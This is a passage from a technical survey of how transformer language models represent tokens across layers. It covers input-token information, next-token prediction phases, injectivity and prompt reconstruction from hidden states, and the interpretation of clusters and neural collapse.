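The recovery in the masked-word model is possible because a single vector can regain information about its own token from other positions, either because attention had copied it there or because the context reveals the word. A layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from, but this limit applies only to all of a layer's vectors together. So when we can read "bank" from a late vector, that position may not have held the information in every earlier layer.

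Voita and colleagues note that mutual information is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they also checked the result using nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed the vectors of 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 vectors of the words most easily confused with it, then counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves looked much like those for mutual information. For example, the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" became harder to tell apart in the upper layers of the next-word and translation models, but separated again in the masked-word model.

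Both measurements depend on distances between vectors, so they are more like direct lookup than a trained map. If other features grow larger, a token could stop determining a vector's neighbours and still be easy to recover with a linear probe. The decline in the next-word model therefore shows that the input token becomes less prominent, but not that it disappears.

Related measurements show what replaces information about the input token. In the next-word model, the previous word gradually matters less to which vectors are close together, while the next word matters more. The model also builds up grammatical information about how a word connects to the words on its left, then drops it as it develops information about what should follow. In the masked-word model, the neighbouring words matter most at layer 2 and less after that.

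In the next-word and translation models, the vectors of frequent tokens change more from layer to layer than those of rare tokens, although the difference fades in the upper layers of the next-word model. In the upper layers of the masked-word model, the vectors of rare tokens change more, presumably because recovering a rare word from a general representation requires a larger change than recovering a common one.

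### Why the last layers differ

The reason for the difference at the last layer lies in how each model uses its final vectors. Both kinds of model compute a score for every word w in the vocabulary, roughly

score(w) = h · u(w)

where h is the final vector and u(w) is a learned output vector for the word. Training increases the score of the correct answer. In a next-word model, the correct answer at "bank" is "raised", so training pushes the final vector towards the output vector of "raised". The model needs "bank" only to the extent that it helps to predict the next word.

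In earlier layers, the vector at "bank" has a second use, because later positions attend to it and may depend on the information that the word was "bank". In a 12-layer decoder, attention in layer 12 uses the vectors from layer 11, and no other position attends to the output of layer 12, so nothing in training favours keeping the input token in that output. In a translation model, by contrast, the decoder attends to the encoder's final vectors, so these still have to represent the words of the sentence.

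Training a masked-word model gives it a direct incentive to keep information about the input token. Of every 100 tokens selected for prediction, the training procedure replaces 80 with the mask symbol and 10 with random words, and leaves 10 unchanged. The model cannot distinguish an ordinary word that was selected from one that was not, but if the word was selected, it is the correct answer about half the time. The model therefore predicts best when its final vector combines the visible word with evidence from the context. At a mask symbol, the final vector should instead represent the word that the symbol replaced.

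Voita and colleagues observed a recovery in the top two layers, but Brunner and colleagues saw no similar recovery in BERT, where tokens became gradually harder to identify. BERT's additional sentence-pair task may have changed its last layer. The two tests also measured different things. Voita and colleagues found that their masked-word model loses information about position with depth, which would lower Brunner's score but not a score based on words alone.

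### How the next token takes over

In a decoder, then, the predicted token should gradually become easier to read than the input token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tracked this change in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a correction

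h′ = (I + A) h + b

so that the model's own output step, applied to h′, would reproduce its final prediction as closely as possible. With A and b set to zero, this becomes the "logit lens", which reads intermediate vectors as if they were final ones. The two methods correspond to the trained map and the direct lookup, but with the predicted token as the target.

Lombardo and colleagues then compared the directions in which A makes its largest corrections from one layer to the next. These directions become more similar at first, stay fairly stable through the middle of the network, and diverge again near the end. They use this pattern to divide each model into three phases.

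| Phase | Average share of layers | Model's final choice ranks first, with trained correction | The same without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | rises from about 20% to 35% of positions | about 1% |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | rises further | 30% to 50% |

In this account, the early layers introduce several candidates for the next token, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the last layers write it into the vector in a form that the output step can use. The first and last phases span a similar number of layers in small and large models, while the middle phase grows with depth. Updates in the last phase are up to ten times as long as earlier ones and concentrate on a few directions. A linear map can find the next token well before the token can be read directly from the vector, so the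 last phase partly changes the form of information that is already there.

The procedure for locating the phase boundaries looks for one in each half of the profile, so it would divide any smooth rise and fall into three phases. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations. They did not test it by altering the vectors, and they did not measure how much of the input token remains in them.

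The 20% at the start may also have a simpler explanation than a set of candidates. A linear map can guess "York" from a vector that represents only the word "New". In other research, on a different model and different text, a table listing the most common next token for each token had an accuracy of 20.1%. Successful next-token predictions in the first layers may therefore be mostly evidence that the current token is still intact.

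The 20.1% comes from *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single vector also contains information about tokens further ahead. They took a vector from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer decoder, and inserted it into the same layer while the model was processing an unrelated prompt. For example, they might take the vector at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and check whether the model would continue the other prompt with "New York City". They got the best results with a prompt of ten vectors trained to bring out this information.

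Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the immediate next token and in the middle layers for the tokens after that, where the best case reached about 48%. At layer 14, linear maps did much worse than the trained prompt for most kinds of token, which means much of this information is not available in a simple form. Accuracy also depended strongly on the model's confidence. For the second token ahead, it ranged from 26% at the lowest confidence to 95% at the highest.

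These figures probably overstate how much a typical vector reveals about tokens beyond the next one. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and they gave the model that token before testing its prediction of the following one. A model given "New" can often guess "York" without the inserted vector. The table of token pairs is meant to account for this, but GPT-J would presumably guess better from "New" than the table does.

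The two peaks occur at different depths, which fits the account of the last layer. Later positions can still use a middle-layer vector, so it helps to keep information about "York" and "City" there. At the last layer only "New" matters, so the model can drop information about the other two words and the input token.

A final vector can also fail to represent the text as a whole. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences. One is about a merger and ends with a CEO saying that the deal was done. The other is about a patient and ends with a surgeon saying that the procedure was done. After "was", the model should predict nearly the same next word in both sentences, so training may bring the two final vectors at "was" close together even though the sentences have little in common.

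Zhang and colleagues tested how well each layer represents a text by cutting long documents in two and matching the halves by their average vectors. Token vectors did well only in the earliest layers, then quickly got worse and recovered only partly towards the end. The value vectors that attention passes on to other positions improved with depth and did clearly better than token vectors in the deeper layers. A value vector is a normalised token vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so it cannot contain information that the token vector lacks. The token vectors that feed these layers must therefore still hold the information that links the two halves, even though comparing them directly no longer matches the halves well.

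## Whether different inputs can end in the same vector

A probe can miss information that is still in the vector. But if two different inputs produce exactly the same vector, no method can tell them apart, so the information that distinguished them is gone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, such collisions have zero probability in a decoder. A model with no collisions is called injective.

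### The theorem and its proof

Let r(s; θ) be the vector at the last token of a prompt s after the last layer, where θ stands for all the model's parameters. The theorem assumes that

- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite;
- every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly;
- the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, so no single value has a positive probability;
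- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for all pairs of distinct prompts s and s′ at once. The proof has three steps.

1. **Analyticity.** For two prompts s and s′, consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². Embeddings, softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all analytic, and so is any combination of them. The distance h is therefore an analytic function of the parameters.

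2. **Collisions have no volume.** An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. A single parameter setting with h above zero rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can set all the layer weights to zero, so that the last vector is simply a token embedding plus a position vector, and choose different values for these. "The bank raised rates" and "The lender raised rates" have the same length and the same last token. For them, one attention head can put almost all of the last token's attention on the second position and copy information from there. Random parameters therefore have zero probability of making a given pair collide. Since there are only finitely many pairs, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

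3. **Training preserves this.** A gradient step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It could cause collisions only by squeezing a region that has volume onto the set without volume. The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volumes. It is analytic too, and when all parameters are zero it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the correct one. This is above zero, so the determinant can vanish only on a set without volume, and no step can do the squeezing. The same holds for any choice of training batches.

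Someone can still build collisions into a model, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the resulting vector. The theorem doesn't cover rounded weights or non-smooth activations, such as the max(0, x) of the original transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 recent models and found that all of them use smooth activations.

The proof leaves some smaller gaps. It covers plain gradient descent, while developers usually train large models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. It also requires the starting values of all parameters to have a joint probability density, but developers normally set the normalisation scales to exactly 1 at the start. The argument may well extend to both cases.

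A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a separate learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, whereas most newer models use rotary embeddings. With rotary embeddings, the prompts "ha", "haha" and "hahaha" are a counterexample if "ha" is one token and there is no beginning-of-text marker. Every position starts with the same vector, and rotation affects only the attention weights, so averaging keeps all positions equal through every layer. The three prompts therefore have identical last-token vectors, whatever the parameters are. Adding a marker at the start breaks this equality, because the repeated tokens then also attend to a different token.

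### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a pair as a collision if all coordinates agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000, and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors.

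| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

These Euclidean distances are not divided by the length of the vectors, so if two vectors double in length without changing direction, the distance between them doubles too. Vectors in Pre-LN models such as Llama grow considerably with depth, so the rise from 0.001 to 0.620 does not show that prompts become easier to tell apart relative to the size of their vectors. The numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives a minimum of 1.274 for Llama's last layer in another comparison and does not explain the difference.

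The same problem affects a test with rounded weights. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored Llama's weights in 4 or 8 bits, the minimum rose from 1.274 to 2.281 and 6.597. They take this as a sign that rounding preserves the separation between prompts. But rounding weights cannot add information about the prompt, so the increase is better seen as a reason not to measure separation by raw distance.

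Five billion comparisons cover only a tiny part of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 16 billion prompts of just two tokens. Two random texts also tend to differ almost everywhere, which makes them easy to separate. An additional test with 343 billion pairs added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the closest vectors. That search is exhaustive for those prompts, but it mostly compares prompts with different last tokens, an easy case because the skip connection helps keep their vectors apart.

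A harder test used 10,000 different openings of 50 tokens, each followed by the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All the prompts lead to the prediction "dog". In Llama, the smallest distance between any two last-token vectors was 0.046 at the first layer and 6.227 at the last, so each vector still contained some information about its opening.

The closest pairs in the main search were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically with one or more extra line breaks at the end of one piece. This resembles a case where theory predicts that vectors become almost equal.

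### Almost equal vectors

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text with a copy that repeats its last token. They prove that the two last-token vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows. They assume that the number of layers is fixed, that the token vectors are bounded, and that the effect of position on attention fades with distance.

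Each token's share of the attention shrinks as a text gets longer, so one extra token changes the average less and less. The skip connection also carries the last token's own vector forward, but that vector is the same in both texts. If the last tokens were different, the skip connection could keep the final vectors apart.

The "ha" example, now with a marker at the start, shows how small the difference becomes. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for the marker and 1 for "ha", and the last token attends equally to all positions. After n repetitions, first-layer attention sets this coordinate to n/(n + 1), which is 0.98039 for 50 repetitions and 0.98077 for 51. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 1/256. Both values round to 0.98047, so this coordinate no longer distinguishes the two prompts. With 32-bit numbers, the values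 for consecutive counts would stay distinct up to about 4,000 repetitions.

The example also shows why the two theorems are compatible. The exact difference is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is positive for every n but tends to zero as n grows. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts and a smallest distance between their vectors. Their theorem guarantees that this distance is positive but gives no positive lower bound for it, and it may be far smaller than a computer can represent.

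Some different prompts must end in the same vector in 16-bit arithmetic if prompts can be long enough. A last-token vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With 128,000 possible tokens at each position, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. No method can therefore recover every possible long prompt from its stored vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so this does not mean that ordinary texts share vectors.

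Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a string and comparing strings that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the last-layer vectors was already near the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly with random digits, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. The texts that Nikolaou and colleagues used for GPT-2 are more like this last case. The smallest distance between their vectors rose with text length at first and then levelled off, but ordinary text rarely contains long runs of one token.

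The convergence also depends on the assumption that the effect of position fades. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. At any even length, the absolute differences between the attention weights add up to about 0.92, out of a possible 2. Rotary embeddings do not guarantee that the effect of position fades, so the theorem may not apply to every model that uses them.

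It is harder to establish whether near-collisions cause errors in practice. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. However, they could not inspect Gemini's vectors, and its performance improved considerably when they added a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The improvement suggests that the model could still access the zero but had failed to use it.

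### Reconstructing the prompt

If no two prompts share a vector, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and one layer's vectors at all positions. Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier vectors, SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. For "The bank raised rates", it first tries tokens until one reproduces the first vector, and so finds "The". It then tries continuations of "The" until one reproduces the second vector, and so on.

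SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. A version that tried tokens in random order was equally accurate but took over an hour per prompt.

SIPIT finds each token by running the model on guesses and checking which one fits the vector, with all earlier tokens already known. Its success therefore does not show that a token can be read directly from a single vector, and it could succeed even at the positions where Feucht and colleagues found that linear probes fail to recover the token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires at most about a million trials. Given only the last vector, the same approach would have to search up to 10^94 prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from that vector alone is possible in principle,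 but leave an efficient method to future work.

SIPIT is guaranteed to identify the right token at a position from an inexact vector only if the error is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce there. If two candidates would produce nearly the same vector, even a small rounding error could lead SIPIT to the wrong token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) tried a different search on GPT-2 Small in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They also used the last-layer vectors at all positions and the tokens recovered so far. They used gradient descent to find any vector that, in place of the next token's embedding, made the model reproduce the target. They then looked up the nearest real tokens and tested them one by one.

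With 1,000 gradient steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. They attribute the gain to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the smaller number of candidates gave about 84%. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and was 47 times as fast as the 10,000-candidate setting.

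When the method chose wrong tokens, they did not reproduce the target vectors. The remaining mismatch was around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts and about ten orders of magnitude larger for the others. The method had therefore failed to find the right token, even though the vectors still distinguished it from the wrong one. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

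Recovering a prompt from a model's output is harder still. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the injectivity result from token vectors to a model's response probabilities, which in theory identify the instructions the model received. To test how much they could recover in practice, they told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and searched for instructions that would explain the numbers. Their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts but only approximated the original wording. Seven common search methods never named the animal.

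### Distinct, separate and readable

Distinct vectors can thus be close together, and even when they are far apart, the information in them can be hard to read. Three constructed cases show how vectors can have one of these properties without another.

| Last-token vectors | Are different prompts distinct in exact arithmetic? | Are they still distinct after rounding? | Can a simple map read the last token? |
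|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with 50 and 51 repetitions of "ha", as calculated above | yes | no | yes |
| Each prompt has its own random vector of length 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Each prompt has the embedding of its last token | no | no | yes |

In the second case, two vectors are typically about 1.4 apart, but nothing in a vector relates it to its prompt. A map trained on some prompts would be useless on new ones, and the only way to decode a vector would be to try prompts until one matched. In the third case, anyone can read "bank" from the vector, but all information about the earlier words is lost.

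Injectivity is also compatible with the collapse of token vectors within one text. In a decoder, the vector at each position is the last-token vector of the text up to that point, so the injectivity theorem also rules out exactly equal vectors within a text. The collapse theorems describe how close the vectors come as depth grows. In the earlier example of pure attention, two token vectors that began at right angles were about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ apart after five layers. That gap is enough for injectivity but of little use for telling the tokens apart by distance.

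## What clusters of token vectors show at depth

Clustering methods compare distances, so they group token vectors by whatever differs most between them. That need not be the input word, even if every vector still reveals the word perfectly. Take four vectors with three coordinates each:

(a, b, 20), (a, −b, 20), (−a, b, 20), (−a, −b, 20)

The first coordinate is *a* for "bank" and −*a* for "lender". The second is *b* if the model will predict "raised" and −*b* if it will predict "cut". The third is the same in all four vectors, like the large component that token vectors share in trained models. K-means with two groups minimises the sum of squared distances between each vector and the centre of its group.

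| | a = 3, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum if the groups follow the input word | 4 | 36 |
| Sum if the groups follow the predicted word | 36 | 4 |
| Best two groups | "bank" and "lender" | "raised" and "cut" |
| Lowest cosine similarity of any pair | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The sign of the first coordinate identifies the word in every vector, even though each group in the right-hand column contains both "bank" and "lender". The mixed groups therefore don't show that the model has stopped distinguishing the two words. In the left-hand column, the groups follow the words and hide the prediction. The result also depends on how many groups the researcher chooses, since with K = 4 every vector gets its own group and neither problem arises.

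The third coordinate raises every cosine above 0.95, so a rule that joins tokens whose cosine exceeds 0.9 puts all the tokens in one cluster, which suggests a collapse. Subtracting the mean, (0, 0, 20), reduces the lowest cosine to −1.

In Voita and colleagues' next-word prediction model, the input word gradually lost influence over which vectors were close together, and the next word gained it. With depth, a decoder's clusters may therefore change from grouping tokens by input word to grouping them by next word, while the input word can still be recovered from the vectors.

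### What real clusters contain

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* compared the clusters at each layer with existing linguistic labels, and counted a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens had the label. What the clusters matched changed with depth:

- At the embedding layer, many clusters shared a string of letters, largely because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Such clusters became fewer at every later layer.
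- Parts of speech and phrase types matched mostly in the middle and upper layers. At the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech.
- Categories of meaning from WordNet, a dictionary database, matched well at the embedding layer and fell off after the middle.
- Clusters of sentence-initial words appeared only in the last layers, where there were 35 of them.

Three annotators also examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. Most of their labels were semantic, such as places in Germany. They examined only the final layer, so there is no comparable figure for the embedding layer, where the WordNet matches suggest that annotators might have judged clusters meaningful just as often.

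The selection of words also affected what the clusters could contain. To save memory, the study left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 vectors, an average of 210 per cluster. A cluster of that size must contain at least 21 different words, so large clusters of a single word were practically impossible.

BERT's clusters are especially likely to match input words, because its training rewards a final vector that identifies the word at its own position. But some also reflect context. Decimal numbers formed two neighbouring clusters, one of percentages and one of sums of money. A number like "9.6" can be either, so the surrounding words must have separated them.

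Clusters are harder to name in a decoder, where the input word and the predicted word differ. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) scaled token vectors to length 1, reduced them to 50 dimensions, and used a density-based method to cluster 100,000 token positions at every layer of nine decoders. The clusters covered about 65% of the tokens in early layers but about 40% in later ones, so describing a late layer by its clusters would leave out most of its tokens.

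The reduction to 50 dimensions used UMAP, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The typical error in the distance between two vectors was 10 to 12 times the average distance in early layers and 3 to 4 times in later ones. Much of this error may come from a difference in overall scale, but a gap between clusters in the reduced space is weak evidence of a gap between the original vectors.

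A language model named the clusters from their most frequent tokens, some example sentences and the tokens that the full model predicted next. Its instructions were to treat the predicted tokens as secondary in the first 40% of the layers and to "weight them heavily when labelling" from 70% onwards. If names refer to predictions more often in late layers, these instructions may be the reason.

Another instruction is for clusters mostly of beginning-of-text markers, and the suggested names include "Biographical article opening". In a decoder, a marker in first position has the same vector in every text, so such a name would describe the example texts rather than the vectors.

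Specht and colleagues classified clusters as input-oriented, output-oriented or both, using a separate prompt that withheld the layer and the cluster's name. They classified 93.4% of 9,398 clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.3% of 11,496 in Qwen3-8B as input-oriented. The rest were classified as both, a label that became more common in late layers, and none were purely output-oriented.

These percentages do not establish that late vectors mainly represent their input tokens. The prompt defined "input" as the current token and everything before it, which is all the information the model has for its prediction, and described the predicted tokens as auxiliary evidence. Vectors that cluster by next word could easily be labeled input-oriented if their preceding contexts have something in common. A more direct test would measure how much cluster membership reveals about the current token and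 about the next one, as Voita and colleagues did for input tokens.

The study by Ustaomeroglu and Qu is much larger, with about 3.9 million token positions from 3,000 documents, but it clusters learned summaries rather than token vectors. Each summary has 128 numbers and is computed from all positions up to that point. Training rewards summaries that make the next one easy to predict, so they tend to keep information that changes slowly. A summary can also contain information from earlier positions that is missing from the current token's vector.

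In another experiment, they gave Pythia-160M, a 12-layer decoder, texts that moved abruptly from one scene to another, such as from a football goal to a rainstorm to a library. In the example they show, the layer-6 vectors for "and" lay close together whatever the scene, while the summaries at "and" lay near other summaries from the same scene. In the worked example's terms, the input word still had the larger coordinate halfway through this model.

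### How much clusters leave out

A few clusters can summarise a layer only if most of the variation lies between them. This happens in neural collapse, which researchers first observed in image classifiers. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) describes how the top-layer vectors of each class converge to their class mean, and the means become equally long and separated by equal angles. Unlike oversmoothing, neural collapse brings together vectors from different inputs with the same correct answer, while keeping the classes apart.

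Wu and Papyan list the conditions under which neural collapse is expected: training approaches zero loss, the labels are free of noise, the classes are balanced, and there are no more classes than vector dimensions. Next-token prediction violates all of these. For example, "The bank" can be followed by "raised" or "cut", so its single vector cannot lie at the mean of both classes.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how far language models are from this state. The study covers 14 decoders with up to 6.9 billion parameters and uses the vectors of the second-last layer. It sorts them by the token that comes next in the text, averages the vectors for each next token, and groups these averages into ten categories with k-means. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

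Σ n(c) σ²(c) + Σ n(c) ‖μ(c) − m(k)‖² + Σ N(k) ‖m(k) − μ‖²

Here n(c) is the number of vectors that precede token c, μ(c) is their mean and σ²(c) their variance. Category k contains N(k) vectors with mean m(k), and μ is the mean of all vectors. The first part is the variation among vectors with the same next token, the second among next tokens in the same category, and the third between categories.

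| Model | Same next token | Between next tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

The first part makes up 79–91% and the last 4–12%, except in GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case. The shares do not change consistently with model size. During the training of Pythia models, the category share peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7%, and later partly recovered in four of six sizes.

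Abrahao calls the largest part "context", but it includes the identity of the current word. In the worked example with a = 3 and b = 1, sorting by predicted word leaves 90% of the variance within the classes, all of it due to the difference between "bank" and "lender". The measured 79% to 91% is therefore an upper limit on the share that comes from the preceding words, and the real share may be well below it.

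A small share of the variance can still be very important, as the 10% for the predicted word is in the same example. But ten categories leave out most of the prediction task. In the four models Abrahao tested, 59% to 64% of the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) came from choosing a token within its category.

Abrahao also proves that the vectors of a category cannot all be equal if the model uses context to choose between its tokens. For a category with two tokens, such as "he" and "she", the average squared distance D of the vectors from their mean satisfies

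D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where q is the average probability of "he" within the category, I is the information that the context provides about the choice, in nats, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two output vectors. With q = 0.5, I = 0.5 and R = 1, D must be at least 2. The proof covers only categories of two tokens. It also leaves open where the spread lies, so the vectors for "he" could all coincide at one point and those for "she" at another. The large variation among vectors with the same next token therefore needs another explanation, such as the ambiguity of "The bank".

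By contrast, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* proves that the best possible solutions for deep transformers trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, are approximately collapsed, and get closer to full collapse as depth grows. But training a language model need not reach one of these solutions, and the measured shares are far from collapse.

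### Clusters as by-products of attention

In the idealised model of Geshkovski and colleagues, attention alone gathers tokens into clusters that last for many layers. If clusters in trained models formed this way, they could be by-products of averaging that the model may not use. Most of the clusters described so far cannot have formed this way alone, because they contain tokens from many separate texts and attention never connects two texts. Their vectors are close because the same weights processed similar words or contexts. In theory, though, attention could group tokens from unrelated texts if the value weights pulled the tokens of every text towards the same direction or its opposite, as in the two-cluster model of Nguyen and colleagues.

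Testing the theory requires looking for clusters within a single text. An informal 2026 forum post, *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, does this for BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT is especially suitable because it applies the same layer repeatedly, as the theory assumes. The post uses about nine texts, including prose, code and mathematical notation, and scales all token vectors to length 1. It then measures the effective rank and the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9, and identifies groups with a density-based method.

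The paper reports clusters in every model and on every ordinary text. The clusters stayed stable over several layers before changing. In GPT-2 Small, the share of pairs above 0.9 reached 87% to 97% on long texts. It reached almost 100% in ALBERT-base but stayed below 30% in the larger ALBERT, even after 48 applications of the layer.

Uncentred cosines could explain the GPT-2 figures. Ethayarajh found an average cosine close to 1 between words from unrelated texts in GPT-2's last layer, so any text would appear to collapse there at a threshold of 0.9. However, GPT-2 did not collapse on a string of one repeated token, which does not fit this explanation well because a component shared by all texts should raise those cosines too. The shared component may be different for such unusual input. The apparent collapse in GPT-2 remains unexplained without centred figures and a comparison across texts.

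The post ran the ALBERT models for up to about 60 applications of the layer, but ALBERT-base normally uses 12. Its near-total collapse beyond the depth it was trained for is evidence about repeated application of the layer, not about the token vectors in normal use.

The evidence for the groups themselves is stronger, because a shared component has little effect on density-based clustering. But attention may not have produced them. All the commas in a text start from nearly the same vector, as do all occurrences of "the", so the text contains groups before the first layer. We would also expect groups to stay stable over several layers if each layer adds only a little to the vector that the skip connection carries forward.

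The theory makes a more specific prediction about energy, which is, up to a constant, the sum of

exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

over all pairs of tokens. It grows as tokens move closer together, and in the idealised model it can never fall. In the forum experiments it fell at some point in every model, on every text and for every value of β. In some layers, then, trained transformers push tokens apart overall.

The post attributes this to the learned value weights. But a causal mask alone can have the same effect, even in the idealised model. Suppose 100 tokens lie on a circle with β = 1, the first at 0 degrees, the second at 90 and the other 98 at 120. The second token can attend only to itself and the first, so it moves towards the first and away from the other 98. Most of those attend mainly to one another and hardly follow it. One pair of tokens is now closer together and almost 98 pairs are further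 apart, so the energy falls. The failed prediction in GPT-2 is therefore no evidence about the value weights.

BERT and ALBERT have no causal mask, so something else must push their tokens apart. The value weights are a plausible cause, but feed-forward layers, which the idealised model omits, also move tokens. The post also concludes that the value weights, rather than the number of dimensions, determine how fast tokens collapse. This conclusion is tentative because the two ALBERT models used to compare dimensions also differ in all their weights.

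The post reports that clustering did not appear in a control run of ALBERT-base with random weights. This seems to conflict with Yu and Zhang, who found that the tokens of an untrained 100-layer ALBERT converge almost completely. Both results can be correct if "clustering" means forming several separate groups, because tokens that have all converged to one point form only one. In that case, the untrained model would have collapsed further than the trained one, and the control would support the claim that training creates distinct groups, but not the claim that training causes tokens to converge.

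A better test of attention's role would be to switch it off in some layers, so that tokens get no new information from each other there, and check whether the groups still form. If they do, repeated words and the feed-forward layers are enough to explain them.

### Checks on a cluster

Each of these problems suggests a check, and each check excludes a different explanation.

| Check | Explanation it rules out |
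|---|---|
| Remove extremely long vectors, then centre the rest | a few huge numbers or a shared component created the pattern |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model | the architecture or repeated words are enough to produce the groups |
| Compare with a random cloud of the same overall shape | k-means has cut a continuous spread into pieces |
| Compare with groupings by input token, position and next token | the cluster reflects something simpler than its name suggests |
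| Repeat with other random seeds, other layers and other texts | the grouping is an accident of one run |
| Change the vectors and observe the model's output | the model does not use the difference between the groups |

The order of the first two steps matters. In the earlier example of 100 vectors at right angles to one another, 99 had length 1 and one had length 1,000. Their mean has a length of about 10 and points almost exactly along the long vector. Centring is meant to remove a shared component, but subtracting this mean adds one to the other 99 vectors, and the cosines between them rise from 0 to about 0.99. In decoders, massive activations at the first token can have this effect, so that token should be excluded before centring.

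Centring also fixes the average cosine between vectors of equal length, however they are arranged, and Abrahao points out that this applies to cluster means too. Ten centred cluster means of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/9, so this value is not evidence of the even spread that neural collapse predicts. Abrahao withdraws earlier claims of even spread that relied on this average.

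An untrained copy of the model is a useful control because it has the same architecture and processes the same text. It can still group vectors by word, because every "the" starts from the same random embedding. In Abrahao's comparison, category structure was about ten times weaker in untrained models than in trained ones, which suggests that training produces most of it.

Comparing k-means groups with shuffled groups is a weak test for clusters, because the two can differ greatly even when there are no clusters. Suppose the vectors vary along one direction and follow a single bell curve. K-means cuts the curve in the middle, and the difference between the two halves accounts for 64% of the variance. When the members are shuffled into groups of the same size, the share is close to zero.

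Abrahao therefore generated random clouds with the same variances and correlations as the real vectors and clustered those too. In earlier comparisons, the real clusters were hundreds of times as strongly separated as shuffled groups, but they were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as strongly separated as clusters in the random clouds. Real categories help determine the variances that the random clouds copy, so this test is strict and may understate the true difference. Even so, the earlier ratios mostly reflected the shape of the cloud.

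#### Baselines from tokens and positions

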